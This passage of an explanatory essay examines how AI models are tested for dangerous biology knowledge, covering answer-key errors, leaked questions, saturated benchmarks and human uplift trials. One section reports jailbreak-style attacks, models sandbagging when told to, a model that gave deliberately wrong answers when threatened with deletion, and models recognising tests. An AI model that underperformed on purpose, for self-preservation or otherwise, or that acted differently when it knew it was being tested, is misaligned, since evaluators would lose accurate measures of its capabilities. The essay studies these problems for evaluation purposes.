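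A smaller problem came from the prompt, which asked for answers in the form "ANSWER: $LETTERS". Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring program treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring.

Both companies argue that their model adds little risk because it does no better than open models that anyone can already download. Question sets suit this argument because a flaw in the questions matters less if it affects all the models alike. But each release raises the standard of comparison for the next. The best model in Meta's report scored 48.1% on the Human Pathogen test, and the weakest of the 13 in Reflection's report scored 48.3%, though the two companies may have used different versions of the test. Successive releases could each add almost no risk but together add a great deal, so a tester also needs a fixed standard, such as the expert score,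 which all 13 models in Reflection's report had already passed.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

All these scores assume that the stored answers are right. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked in turn whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option was the stored answer. They also looked for each question's original source. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions had an error. Weighting the results by subject, the researchers estimated an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole.

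In virology the rate was 57%. About a third of the virology questions had the wrong letter stored as the answer, probably because of an error when a program copied them from a textbook. For one question about how to prevent Ebola outbreaks, the stored answer was to send the American army to West Africa. In college chemistry, the program split some long questions in the middle, so the second half became option A and the real option D disappeared.

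Removing the faulty questions raised Llama 3.1 405B's virology score from 57% to 93% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 60% to 91%. The original scores had greatly understated what these models knew about viruses.

The changes in ranking are less convincing. Gema and colleagues report that the Llama model moved from 16th place to first, but the earlier ranking includes dozens of models and the later one only ten. Only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound, so one question is worth 2.3 points, the entire gap between first and fifth place.

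Errors also limit what a high score can mean. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that leading models now score over 90% on MMLU. If 6.5% of the questions are faulty, errors in the answer key may account for a large part of the gap between those scores and 100%, and a model could reach 99% only by matching many of the key's wrong answers.

### How a search for hard questions collects errors

*Humanity's Last Exam*, created in response to such scores, contains 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions by specialists in dozens of subjects. Its makers meant it to be the last academic test of its kind. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, became suspicious of some of the exam's answers and audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions.

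*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse's search system looked for published evidence on each answer and independent experts also assessed the answers. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, then ran its own check and put the share of wrong answers at 18%. On a health-related subset, the share rose from 18% to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count against an answer. The audits' results may therefore differ partly because they treat disagreement among experts differently.

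Ríos attributes the errors to the makers' decision to select questions that frontier models got wrong. A question with a wrong stored answer looks difficult because a model that knows the subject will give a different answer. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have wrong stored answers, and that the models solve 80% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. Of every 1,000 submissions, the makers would keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, raising the share of errors from 5% to 21%. If the models improve and solve 90% of the sound questions, the share rises to 34%. The questions that models get wrong therefore need more careful checking as the models improve.

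The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse has since released a smaller set of questions that passed its audit. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a new set of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Its review criteria included "factual", "gradable" and "objective" as well as "difficult".

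Mathematics tests have this problem too. Even a program that compares numbers perfectly will mark a correct answer wrong if the stored answer is wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems, because errors affected 42% of them.

### Which formats hide a bad answer

Errors in the answer key are hardest to spot in multiple-choice tests. If the key wrongly lists B and a model chooses C, the correct answer, the tester sees an ordinary mistake. The model gives no reasoning that might prompt someone to recheck the key, and a weaker model may get the mark by guessing B. Testers can still use item response theory to flag the question, but they need results from many models.

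Written answers give testers more evidence for spotting faulty questions. If five models from different companies all reply "the template DNA" and the stored answer is "the primers", somebody should check the question. Answer matching won't flag it, because it only compares each reply with the stored answer. A judge that grades without seeing the stored answer is less accurate overall, but it can accept a reply that the stored answer contradicts. A tester could run both methods and read the replies they grade differently.

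Multiple-response questions are especially vulnerable to errors in the answer key, because one wrongly marked statement makes the key wrong for the whole question. If the question writer is wrong about 1% of statements, almost 10% of ten-statement questions will have a faulty key. A model that judged every statement correctly would then score about 90% on these questions, and one that shared the writer's mistakes would score higher.

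The usual fault in an open-ended question is an omission from the marking guidance, which the UK institute's rounds of trial answers can reveal. Tests that use a program to check the answer directly, such as the simulated PCR in LABBench2, don't need a stored answer, but the program can also have faults.

### Leaked questions

Even when a question set's answer key has no errors, a model's score can still be misleading if the answers were in its training data. Memorized answers, like lucky guesses, add points on questions the model could not otherwise solve. If a model could solve 40% of the questions on its own and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of the set, it scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 52%.

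Faulty questions can help detect this, because a model that works out its own answers should rarely agree with a wrong key. Frequent agreement suggests that it has memorised the key. Gema and colleagues found that on professional law and formal logic, models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better, and they considered memorisation a possible reason. The law results may have another explanation. Many of the faulty law questions don't say which country's law applies, and a model that assumes American law will choose the key's answer without having seen it. The test is much better evidence of memorisation if it uses only questions where the key's answer is plainly false.

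Another check is to compare public questions with new private ones. In its May 2024 tests, AISI gave the models 95 public hacking puzzles and ten private ones that its experts had written. Each puzzle asks the model to find a hidden piece of text, so a program can score the answers exactly. The models did about equally well on both kinds, and the institute concluded that leaked solutions probably didn't explain the results. But with only ten private puzzles, the standard error at a 50% success rate is 16 percentage points, so the institute could easily have missed a considerable effect.

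Private questions stay private only if the company that runs the model doesn't keep them, so the AI Security Institute mentions guarantees against logging as one way to protect its tests. Private sets are also hard for others to use. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe their work on Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 70 tests that they created with the UK institute and others. They found no standard way to get results on private sets and would like a central, trusted body to hold those sets.

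Secrecy also prevents outside audits. Researchers discovered the errors in MMLU and *Humanity's Last Exam* because both are public. Nobody outside the UK institute can tell how many of its stored criteria are wrong, although its experts and repeated trial rounds should keep the number down. A possible compromise is to let independent experts check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If they found ten errors in 100 questions, they could estimate the error rate at roughly 5% to 18%, which is precise enough to distinguish a carefully made set from one like MMLU's virology questions.

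### When most models pass

Even a well-designed question set that stays secret eventually becomes too easy. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that leading models rose from about 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024 to 85% within the following year. On *Humanity's Last Exam* they rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 85% has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the remaining 15 points leave room for only a few clearly different results.

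The WMDP biology questions are in a similar position. Two open models from 2025 scored 86%, and part of any score on this set comes from clues in the answer options, which is why O'Brien and colleagues made their repaired versions. Another high score adds little, because many models already have one, but a low score is still informative. If a developer has tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model, a score of 40% instead of 80% is a large effect.

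The harder sets leave more room for improvement, but the models' scores on some of them are now close together. Five of the 13 models in the Beam report scored between 60% and 61% on the Human Pathogen test. Beam came first, but with 100 questions even a lead of several points could be due to chance. The open-ended World-Class Biology set separates the models somewhat better. The leader is ten points ahead of Beam, though the models ranked closest to Beam have almost the same score as it does.

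### Refusals, deliberate mistakes and recognised tests

A low score may also have nothing to do with ability. Gema and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on MMLU's human sexuality questions, and 94% after they removed the faulty ones. They would have had to remove more than 60% of the questions to raise the score that much, a higher share than was faulty in virology, the worst subject. More likely, the model or a filter around it declined many questions in the first run.

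In safety testing, refusals also raise the question of whether a model tricked into answering still answers well. AISI tested this in May 2024 with harmless questions on subjects close to those of its harmful ones. It measured the models' accuracy before and after applying the same kinds of attack that made them comply with harmful requests. Accuracy did not fall substantially, which suggests that models can still answer correctly when these attacks make them comply.

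A model might also answer badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that models can do this when told to, but it had no evidence of them doing it without being told. In one of Reflection's tests, researchers told Beam that it would be deleted if it was found to have advanced knowledge. Beam then gave wrong answers often enough for them to study, and a second model monitoring it usually detected this. AISI's detectors, however, became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, perhaps because they confused honest mistakes with deliberate ones.

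Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Reflection counts how often Beam's reasoning mentions this, but accepts that Beam may recognise a test without mentioning it. Exam questions are easy to recognise, which is another reason to write questions as a real user would.

### The turn to longer tasks

Testers increasingly prefer tasks that a model has to carry out over many steps. In its first results, AISI described the chemistry and biology questions as tests of knowledge retrieval and said that it was developing longer tasks in planning and carrying out scientific work. By the end of 2025 its methods also included long-form tasks, in which a model writes a complete protocol, and agent tasks, in which it uses software tools by itself. Language models mark the protocols from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means that an essential component is missing. AISI has tried out some of the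 protocols in a laboratory to check the marks.

Abbas and colleagues list "Agentic/task-based over simple Q&A" among their criteria for choosing new tests for Inspect Evals. They also want tests that are hard for frontier models and show differences between them, a condition that many older question sets no longer meet. The collection still includes GPQA, however.

The Beam report shows why a tester might want both kinds. In one task, an agent must divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. It can write and run programs for up to two and a half hours. A program then checks the length, number and overlaps of the pieces, and whether they add up to the original sequence. Beam came first on the Human Pathogen questions but 11th of 13 models on this task, succeeding in 23 of 28 completed attempts. In four of its five failures, the pieces lacked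 valid overlaps. At least for this model, knowing about laboratory work appears to be a different skill from carrying out a design without a mistake.

The task used only ten sequences, so the ranking is uncertain, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten at least once in three tries. Longer tasks can therefore become too easy as quickly as questions do, and they cost far more to replace. In these tasks, a broken tool also produces the same score as a lack of ability, so Abbas and colleagues ask contributors to read the records whenever an agent solves nothing. With questions, they can repeat the whole test several times and calculate a margin of error if they can afford it. When a full run is too expensive, their contributors limit it to 10% to 20% of the questions or a budget of $100.

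## Trials with people: what a high score fails to show

Questions and longer tasks both test a model by itself. Testers who treat a high score as a warning also assume that a model that answers expert questions well would help a person do the corresponding work. For that to happen, the person must ask for the right thing, recognise a good answer and carry it out.

The technician with the empty gel could fail at any step. If the technician writes only "My PCR didn't work" and doesn't mention the positive control, the model has no reason to rule out the enzyme. If the model suggests six causes, the technician may test the wrong one, or test the right one and contaminate the tube. A question-and-answer test covers none of these steps, because an expert has already put the relevant facts into the question, a grader recognises the good answer, and nobody has to act on it.

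An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. In a randomised trial, people are assigned to the two groups by chance, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck.

### Asking and recognising

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

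The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so about 26 percentage points were lost before the user had a condition to recognise. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was rightly sent to emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

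Users then left about half of the remaining relevant conditions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was smaller on the choice of what to do, where each response was a single answer. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms.

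Users with some training may gain much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 68 students. With a model's help, 77.5% of the students' top-ranked diagnoses were correct, compared with 32.4% without it. Medical students know which findings matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis, but training may not explain the whole difference between the two trials, which also used different cases.

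### Novices and computer-based biology

Novices can improve too, at least at answering questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

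The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the multiple-response sets in the Beam report, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so novices with models may have outscored them partly because they took longer.

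The novices often did worse than the models they were using:

| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best) |

Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one can lose points by rejecting the good one. Novices scored about the same as the average model on the Human Pathogen test. They beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, but a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, which may have helped them.

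The size of the benefit is uncertain because only ten people, all from outside science and engineering, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. Each person worked both with and without models, which controls for differences in ability, but ten people can't represent novices in general. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Some participants in both groups had experience testing models or writing prompts.

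Trials of written plans also show benefits, though not in every field. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts in the UK institute's tests were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol with AI models as with the internet alone. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had experts rate non-experts' plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Plans made with the model's help sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert's, but such instructions add little if people can do nearly as well without them, and the researchers confirmed a material benefit over public tools in only one of the four fields.

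### Carrying it out: a laboratory trial

In all these studies, participants submitted an answer or a plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use it together with frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

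The main measure was success in three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show a benefit or rule one out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The tasks proved much harder than expected, which left the trial with little power to detect a difference. If AI help had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about one time in four.

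The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which can draw on the more common successes in single tasks. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from succeeding about a quarter less often with AI help to succeeding more than two and a half times as often. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The analysis is weaker evidence than a planned test would give, because the researchers added it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

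For the core tasks together, the interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by these figures gives a range of about 5% to 16% with AI help. A government might be reassured by 5% but see 16% as a reason to act.

There were signs that AI helped along the way. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These steps are not independent, however, because people who get past an early step are more likely to reach the later ones. On the core task that most participants completed, the success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

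Part of the problem was how people used the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture can show a problem that a novice can't describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. But heavier use of the models did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could test this. On another task the models often gave wrong answers, so better prompting might not have closed the gap.

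### Do question scores predict people's results?

According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in both biology trials could use o3. With models of about the same generation, novices' odds of a correct answer roughly quadrupled on the computer-based tasks, while success in the laboratory barely changed, if at all. This comparison is loose because the participants and tasks differed, and it can't show which models helped more because people in both trials could switch between several.

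Bean and colleagues tested the same models on 236 multiple-choice questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Replacing the users with a language model did not solve the problem. When GPT-4o played the patient and consulted the same models, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users. Its choices also varied too little, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario it chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none.

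Nobody appears to have tested whether open-ended questions predict people's results better than multiple-choice ones. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) comes closest. It had people answer 396 MMLU questions with help from GPT-4o or the small Llama 3.1 8B, and also scored the models alone in two ways. A model's accuracy in a subject differed from its users' by an average of 21 percentage points when it had to reply with just a letter, and by 10 points when it could reply freely.

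Both prompts included the answer options, however, so the experiment shows the value of letting a model write out its answer, not of removing the options. The model's accuracy in free replies was also a poor predictor of users' accuracy on individual questions, with a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if users had performed like the model. The gap between the two models shrank from 25 points to between 5 and 9 when people used them. Users left out information that the stronger model needed, but sometimes caught the weaker model's mistakes.

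In the medical trial, even open-ended questions were a poor guide to how well people did with a model's help. The models scored 94.9% when they named conditions in their own words, without options, about 60 points above their users. Open-ended questions may still be a better guide than multiple choice, since the model has to produce the advice itself. A question written like a novice's first message, with the positive control left out, would be closer to real use, but it still wouldn't test whether a person could recognise the answer or act on it.

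A proper test would give several models the same questions in both formats, then measure how well people do with each model. It would need more than the two or three models in these studies, because with only three, a score unrelated to people's results would still rank the models in the right order by chance one time in six.

### Questions as a first screen

The best defence of question sets is that they are only needed to pick out the models that need a closer look. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen would always add other methods for a full assessment, but a trial for every release is hardly possible. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and planning a release. The laboratory trial occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive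 cyberattacks*, a hacking trial that the UK institute commissioned, took from September 2025 to January 2026 to test 157 people.

Money is less of an obstacle. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the laboratory trial, writes for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Running an existing question set on each new model costs little more than the computing, but Righetti points out that models now beat most sets within months, which reduces this advantage. He sees people who can organise trials as the scarce resource.

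Medical research suggests that some of the delay is avoidable. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. This was mainly because 62% of the trials used a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. Half of the trial reports also didn't specify the version tested, so readers can't match their results with a score on a question-and-answer test.

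A low score can be informative even without a trial, but it is strong evidence only if the testers searched hard for a better one. If a model can't answer the questions after testers have tried the best prompts and tools, a novice who asks less skilfully is unlikely to get the answers from it. This argument fails if the model refused or answered badly on purpose, or if the questions didn't cover the knowledge that matters. People can also get more from a long conversation than a tester gets from a single reply, as the novices may have done on Humanity's Last Exam.

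To be useful, the screen must also clear some models without a trial. Suppose ten models are waiting and one of them could really help a novice. If only that model and two others score above the experts, the testers need three trials instead of ten. If all ten do, the testers still need ten trials. Righetti thinks biology has largely reached this point. Companies could once cite below-expert scores as evidence of low risk, but models now beat experts on most of these question sets.

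He proposes trials about twice a year, each with several models, and question sets for the releases in between. The trials would show how a given score relates to people's results, but they would need careful interpretation. A trial can understate the risk, because participants may be slower to learn to use a model than a determined attacker, and better tools may appear later. It can also overstate the risk by giving participants things an attacker would have to obtain, such as the equipped laboratory and materials that Hong and colleagues provided.

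The proposal also depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds a problem in a model that runs only on the company's own computers, the company can tighten the safeguards. It can't do that once people have downloaded an open model such as Beam, so open models have to be tried before release.
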